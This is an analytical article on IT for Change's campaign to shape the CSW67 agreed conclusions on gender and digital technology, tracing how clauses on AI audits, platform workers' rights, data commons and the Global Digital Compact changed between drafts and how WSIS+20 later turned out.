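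Under multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical bodies make policy alongside governments. The declaration rejects the present system and blames "corporate-controlled discourses of multistakeholderism" for sustaining it. In the charter, Gurumurthy and Chami argue that big technology companies dominate multistakeholder forums and can't be trusted to govern themselves. They want a new, independent UN body on digital transformation, which would start public deliberation on a global digital constitution.

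If governments take over, they may shut out NGOs along with the companies. The closed negotiations at CSW67 are a reason for concern. Many civil society groups also value the present arrangement. In a joint statement in ARTICLE 19's *UN*, civil society organisations welcomed multistakeholder participation in the Global Digital Compact.

IT for Change would reply that it wants to reduce the power of companies and keep a place for everyone else. In December 2025 the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change asked UN negotiators to return to the wording of the 2005 Tunis Agenda, under which governments should manage the internet together, openly and democratically, and other groups should take part in their own roles. The Forum is a coalition of trade unions, feminist groups and others. Its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* lists DAWN, Oxfam and IT for Change among the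 members.

Governments can treat companies and NGOs differently. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, but lets NGOs attend its meetings as observers. However, governments agreed on what was wrong with tobacco. They don't agree about technology companies, and some would welcome a reason to keep human rights groups out. The "respective roles" wording would also let governments decide how small the NGOs' role should be.

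### What the UN agreed in 2024 and 2025

WACC, a network that promotes communication rights, describes the 2024 Compact as non-binding in its *Recommendations on the implementation of the Global Digital Compact*, so the Compact couldn't provide the binding framework that the charter demanded. On AI, the Compact called for an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue. On data, it supported trusted flows across borders and asked for a UN working group on data governance, which may consider how to share the benefits of data. This falls short of giving source communities a first claim, but it puts one of IT for Change's main concerns on an official agenda.

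In May 2024, IT for Change and its allies praised the draft Global Digital Compact's new language on concentrated market power and the right to development, but complained that the concrete commitments on human rights had shrunk (Global Digital Justice Forum, *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact*, 2024). IT for Change was more critical by August, when its *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024) listed five gaps, including the omission of development finance and a "status-quoist vision of data governance".

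Research ICT Africa, which had helped run the charter's African consultation, was less critical of the adopted Compact. Ndlovu (2024) reports in *United Nations publishes Global Digital Compact* that the organisation found key issues missing but considered the text a good foundation.

The 20-year review of WSIS ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted an outcome document by consensus. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that the document welcomes the AI panel and the global dialogue. WACC's *WSIS+20 Outcomes* lists in its summary the working group on data governance and a call for safeguards against human rights violations from digital technologies.

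The review went against IT for Change on multistakeholder governance. Its outcome document gives a permanent mandate to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where companies, governments and civil society discuss internet policy. According to Digital Watch's *Morning session*, many speakers at the closing meeting praised the forum as a success of the multistakeholder approach. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) concludes that the document reaffirms core principles and doesn't try to resolve every issue from the review.

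*The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, published on Bot Populi, where IT for Change's staff also publish, is harsher. It criticises governments for not adopting a precautionary approach, and finds that the outcome seems to have "sidestepped the axis of exclusion".

IT for Change (2025) addressed the General Assembly on the day the outcome was adopted. It described a worker in India who folds hand towels hundreds of times a day with a camera strapped to their head, producing training data for an AI system that will never solve the worker's own problems. The outcome is a General Assembly resolution, so it couldn't give that worker a legal claim to the data or to a share of the profits, which would require India to pass a law.

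## How much of what IT for Change asked for is in the agreed conclusions?

Governments adopted some wording IT for Change would have liked, but much of it was in the zero draft before the organisation published its criticism. Negotiators then removed several of the clauses that would have put the most pressure on technology companies. The adopted text contains very little on public money for digital infrastructure or collective control of data, the two issues that mattered most to IT for Change.

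### The essay and its four demands

Shortly before the session, Gurumurthy and Chami criticised the draft in *The Structural Blindspot* (2023), an essay published by Bot Populi. The DataSyn Team presented what looks like the same essay under a different title. *The Structural Blindspot* mainly objects that the draft supported women's participation in digital life but reduced this to internet access and products designed with women in mind. It argues that the growth of extreme inequality is connected to the growing power of a few technology companies, and that the draft did not address this connection.

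They gave ChatGPT, then a few months old, as an example of what happens when developers underinvest in good data and in the people who label it. They also criticised governments for using technology to police women and for automating welfare in ways that exclude people. They called digital technology "deep structure", meaning that it shapes who has power and is never just a neutral tool.

The essay makes four demands of the agreed conclusions:

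- **Companies.** Governments should set binding duties on transparency and accountability, with independent public oversight and audits both before and after a system is in use. Women who work through platforms should have basic labour rights, including freedom from surveillance by algorithms.
- **Public money.** Public finance should come first in building digital infrastructure. Rich countries should commit to specific aid targets for it, and international lenders should get new mandates to help poorer countries develop their own technology.
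- **Data.** Rules should go beyond protecting personal data. Women should benefit from data held in common and have an equal part in managing their community's data.
- **Governance.** The text should cite paragraphs 35 and 61 of the WSIS Tunis Agenda, so that other groups contribute to digital policy but states remain responsible for making it.

In the 6 March speech, Chami repeated the request for aid targets and also asked that half of the value created by the digital economy go to the poorest half of the population by 2030, a target from the charter.

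### What changed between February and March

The Commission on the Status of Women's zero draft of 1 February and its revisions of 1 and 12 March show when most of the changes were made.

| Subject | Zero draft | IT for Change's request | Adopted text | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | "Mandatory requirements" for assessments and due diligence | Binding duties, with audits before and after release | Periodic assessments, with due diligence "as appropriate" | "Mandatory" was gone by 1 March; "as appropriate" came after 12 March |
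| AI audits | Compulsory audits, and an end to harmful systems that nobody fixes | Independent public oversight | Audits remain, but the clause on ending systems is gone | After 12 March |
| Platform workers | A minimum wage and social protection | Basic labour rights and no surveillance by algorithms | Collective bargaining, but no minimum wage | By 1 March |
| Aid | General aid targets | Targets for digital infrastructure | General aid targets | No change |
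| Pooled data | "Global data commons" | A commons that women help to manage | "Global data commons" | No change |
| Personal data | Women "control" their data | Rights beyond personal data | Adds women's "ownership" | By 1 March |
| Role of states | A multistakeholder approach | The Tunis Agenda on states' responsibility | Multistakeholder wording, plus the WSIS vision of an information society | By 1 March |
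| Global Digital Compact | The Compact should advance women's rights | Use the Compact to call for binding obligations | No mention | After 12 March |

### Companies and platform work

The zero draft had a fairly strong paragraph on impact assessments, which study whom a technology might harm, and due diligence, the work a company does to find and prevent such harm. By 1 March, the drafters had merged it with a paragraph on human rights and what appear to be four new proposals, and the merged text no longer included the word "mandatory".

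The merger also changed who would carry out the assessments. Under the zero draft, governments would have required them by law. The revised sentence asks governments to carry them out and invites companies and others to do the same, but companies can decline.

In their essay, Gurumurthy and Chami wanted audits that were "pre-emptive and post-facto". The Commission on the Status of Women's revision of 1 March came close to this, calling for assessments "ex ante and ex post", meaning before and after. Those words were gone by 12 March, but "periodic" remained. Periodic assessments are still useful because an AI system can change after release, which a single assessment would miss. But they don't guarantee that anyone checks a system before women have to use it.

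The clause on AI audits lasted longer. In the zero draft, governments were to require audits of AI systems, and any system found to have gender bias or to violate human rights would have to be "continually improved or terminated". The clause was still in the Commission's 12 March revision, without square brackets, so the negotiators removed it in the last few days.

Suppose a government uses AI to decide who gets a maternity benefit, and an audit finds that the system wrongly rejects women who live in rural areas. Under the zero draft, the government should then fix the system or switch it off. The adopted text keeps the call for an audit but drops the clause on how to respond to the findings. The loss is limited, because a government could have satisfied the old clause by promising improvements for years. Still, a possible shutdown gives a company a reason to take an audit seriously.

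The zero draft included a minimum wage for women in the platform economy. In the revision of 1 March, governments replaced it with the right to organise and bargain collectively, in a broader paragraph on technology jobs. A minimum wage would help a cleaner who finds work through an app, even if she has never met another worker on it. Collective bargaining could win her more than the minimum, including limits on how the app tracks her, but only if she has a union and the company has to negotiate with it. Many platforms classify their workers as self-employed, which makes both a minimum wage and bargaining rights harder to enforce.

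IT for Change could reasonably count the bargaining right as a gain, although the essay didn't ask for it by name. The essay asked for surveillance by algorithms to be addressed, but neither March version of the paragraph does so.

### Public money

The paragraph on aid was unlikely to change. In it, the Commission asks rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, including 0.15% to 0.20% for the least developed countries. The Commission had used versions of the paragraph at six earlier sessions, and the 2023 version was already marked as closed by 1 March. Chami asked for digital aid targets on 6 March, after negotiators had finished with the most obvious place to put them.

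Governments could have put a target in another paragraph, still open on 12 March, on digital infrastructure and the transfer of technology to developing countries. They were arguing over whether the transfer should be on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning more cheaply than the market would offer. Richer and poorer countries have long disagreed about this, and the issue is close to IT for Change's concerns. But the paragraph contained no sum of money and didn't favour public ownership of the infrastructure.

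The March revisions moved away from the essay in one respect, adding a paragraph with a request that governments "attract and support private investment and innovation" in digital technology. IT for Change wanted public finance to come first, but the zero draft had already treated public and private investment as equals.

A dedicated aid target might not have brought much money, because most donor countries have never met the general aid target. It could also have taken aid away from clinics and schools. IT for Change's case would have been stronger with an estimate of the infrastructure's cost and the share aid should cover. Chami's other target was half of digital value for the poorest half. The nearest wording in the drafts is a call for "fair distribution of the benefits of digital technologies", with no figure attached.

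### Data

The phrase "global data commons" was already in the zero draft, and the Bureau had taken it from the Secretary-General's report, so IT for Change may not deserve credit for what looks like its biggest success. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence, as one example of how to share the benefits of technology. Neither revision puts it in square brackets.

The phrase's vagueness may have helped it stay in the agreed conclusions. A government could read it as open data, free for the largest AI companies to use, while IT for Change could read it as the community-run pool described in its charter. Campaigners can therefore quote the phrase, but not as evidence that governments accepted community rights.

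The new wording on personal data is also less helpful than it sounds. The zero draft asked governments to strengthen women's ability to "create, curate and control" their personal data. The 1 March revision added that women should "have ownership" of it, and governments kept the idea in the agreed conclusions.

Individual ownership gives each woman a claim over her own record but gives her community no joint say over the whole dataset. It might even weaken the community's position, because a company could offer each woman a small payment for her pregnancy record and, if enough women accepted, get its dataset without negotiating with the community. Individual ownership can therefore conflict with community stewardship, even though both seem to give women more power.

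### Who makes digital policy

On governance, the adopted text uses WSIS language but leaves out the part that IT for Change asked for. Paragraph 13 recalls the vision of an information society in which everyone can create, use and share information, closely following the declaration that governments adopted at the first WSIS meeting in Geneva in 2003. An early draft, dated 1 March, departed slightly from that wording, but by 12 March negotiators had moved back towards it, as they often do with agreed language.

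The agreed conclusions omit the two Tunis Agenda paragraphs that the essay named, and they still support a multistakeholder approach. Governments could accept the Geneva vision whether or not they thought companies should help make the rules, because it doesn't commit them to either view.

The reference to the Global Digital Compact changed more than any other clause in the table. In the zero draft, governments were to "ensure" that the Compact advanced women's rights. In the 1 March text, they only had to "consider" including a gender-responsive approach in it. The 12 March text had a stronger verb, "integrate", but the Compact's name was in square brackets. The final text doesn't mention the Compact.

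This was a loss for IT for Change, which had hoped to use CSW67 to lay the groundwork for the Compact. A sentence that all governments had accepted in March 2023 would have been useful in those later talks. The CSW67 negotiations were closed, so it isn't clear who objected or why. Some governments may not have wanted one UN process to instruct another that had barely started.

### Was the essay fair to the draft?

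The essay correctly identified the zero draft's main omission, which is that it doesn't mention monopolies or the concentration of data in a few companies. The draft treats companies mostly as partners to encourage, and even compulsory audits wouldn't change their business model.

But the essay unfairly claims that the zero draft was limited to internet access and better design. The draft already included mandatory impact assessments and AI audits, a minimum wage for platform workers, a data commons and a reference to the Global Digital Compact. Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledge none of these. They even urge governments to invoke the Compact, though the Bureau had already done so.

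Two of their quotations also leave out relevant context. They quote the phrase "millions of decent and quality jobs created by the digital transition" as proof of a naive view of the digital economy. In the zero draft, the phrase ends a sentence of concern about the "uneven distribution of power and financial resources" and about women's inability to get those jobs. The words "promoting work-life balance" come from a long paragraph that also includes calls for childcare, parental leave, public services and a measure of the value of unpaid care work. They could still call that paragraph tired, since most of it came from earlier sessions, but it is more ambitious than the quotation suggests.

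A third quotation is harder to trace. The essay criticises the draft for asking transnational corporations to "avoid human rights violations or gender bias", but this phrase isn't in the zero draft. The nearest match in the 1 March revision is the clause on AI audits, which contains the words "human rights violations or gender bias" but tells governments to have harmful systems improved or terminated, a much tougher instruction than "avoid". The authors may have been quoting a list of governments' proposals that circulated in February, or paraphrasing from memory. The other quotations fit both the zero draft and the revision, so they don't show which version the authors used.

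The essay's omissions matter for tactics as well as accuracy, because the clauses it passes over were among those that governments later weakened. IT for Change might have done more good by praising the mandatory assessments and the minimum wage, and asking friendly delegations to defend them, than by calling the whole vision "glib and tired". But it was writing for a wider public and for the longer debate on the Compact, and a list of clauses to defend would have interested few readers outside the negotiations.

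### Did IT for Change influence the wording?

There is no public evidence that IT for Change influenced the agreed conclusions, and matching words aren't enough to prove that it did. For example, the essay and the adopted text both mention a data commons, but so did the draft that the essay criticised.

Gurumurthy called for new data rights on the Commission's expert panel on 14 March, but that could not have put "ownership" in the text, because the word had been there for nearly two weeks. The bargaining right and the WSIS vision were also in the text by 1 March, before any of IT for Change's events in New York, so they could not have come from those events. All the clauses in the table that changed after 12 March moved away from what the organisation wanted.

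The essay could have reached a delegation in February, but the matching language could also have come from elsewhere. The most suggestive match is the phrase "ex ante and ex post", which regulators use all the time. Trade unions had good reason to press for collective bargaining, and the WSIS vision was twenty years old. The revision of 1 March gives each new paragraph a code. Paragraph 13 has the code 9.6, apparently because it was the sixth addition proposed after paragraph 9. The codes don't identify the government that proposed a paragraph, let alone the organisation that may have suggested it.

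The expert paper of October 2022 had a better chance of influencing the agreed conclusions, and some of its ideas overlap with the 30 recommendations that the zero draft took from the Secretary-General's report. Gurumurthy and Chami had asked for public data pools, human rights checks on companies and a role for the Global Digital Compact, and the recommendations include a data commons, impact assessments and the Compact.

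The paper's central and most distinctive proposal is missing, however. The 30 recommendations include nothing on public digital innovation or on states building cloud services, online marketplaces or data pools. The closest is a request to support "public and private digital tools and services", which leaves open who should build them. The paper may have helped to get impact assessments and a data commons into the recommendations, but other experts at the October meeting could also have proposed them.

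A delegation's written proposal that used IT for Change's language, or a negotiator's recollection of where a sentence came from, would be better evidence of its influence. Without either, the fairest conclusion is that IT for Change was one of many groups asking for broadly similar things.

### How others judged the outcome

UN Women's executive director, Bahous (2023), told governments in *CSW67 closing statement* that they had set "the global normative framework on gender equality, technology and innovation". UN Women published the speech under a headline that called the conclusions "game-changing". It had convened the experts and supported the session, so it had an interest in presenting the result as a success. Governments can also ignore the framework without penalty, so any change it brings is likely to be slow.

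The Women's Rights Caucus, a coalition of feminist organisations, was also pleased, though more cautiously. It welcomed the conclusions despite "significant pushback on fundamental issues" (Murray, 2023, *UN Commission on the Status of Women makes Renewed Commitment*).

The drafts show some of that pushback. On 1 March, references to LGBTI women and to sexual orientation and gender identity were in square brackets, and by 12 March those references had been removed. The term "technology-facilitated" violence was still in brackets in several places on 12 March, as was the phrase "in all their diversity". After defending such wording for two weeks, a coalition could have been relieved that any text was agreed.

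IT for Change had less reason to be pleased with the agreed conclusions, because it was asking a different question, about who owns the technology and who profits from it. It doesn't seem to have published a detailed assessment of them. Its later submissions on the Global Digital Compact suggest that it remained unsatisfied, since they repeat its demands for public finance and a different approach to data, which governments had left out of the conclusions.
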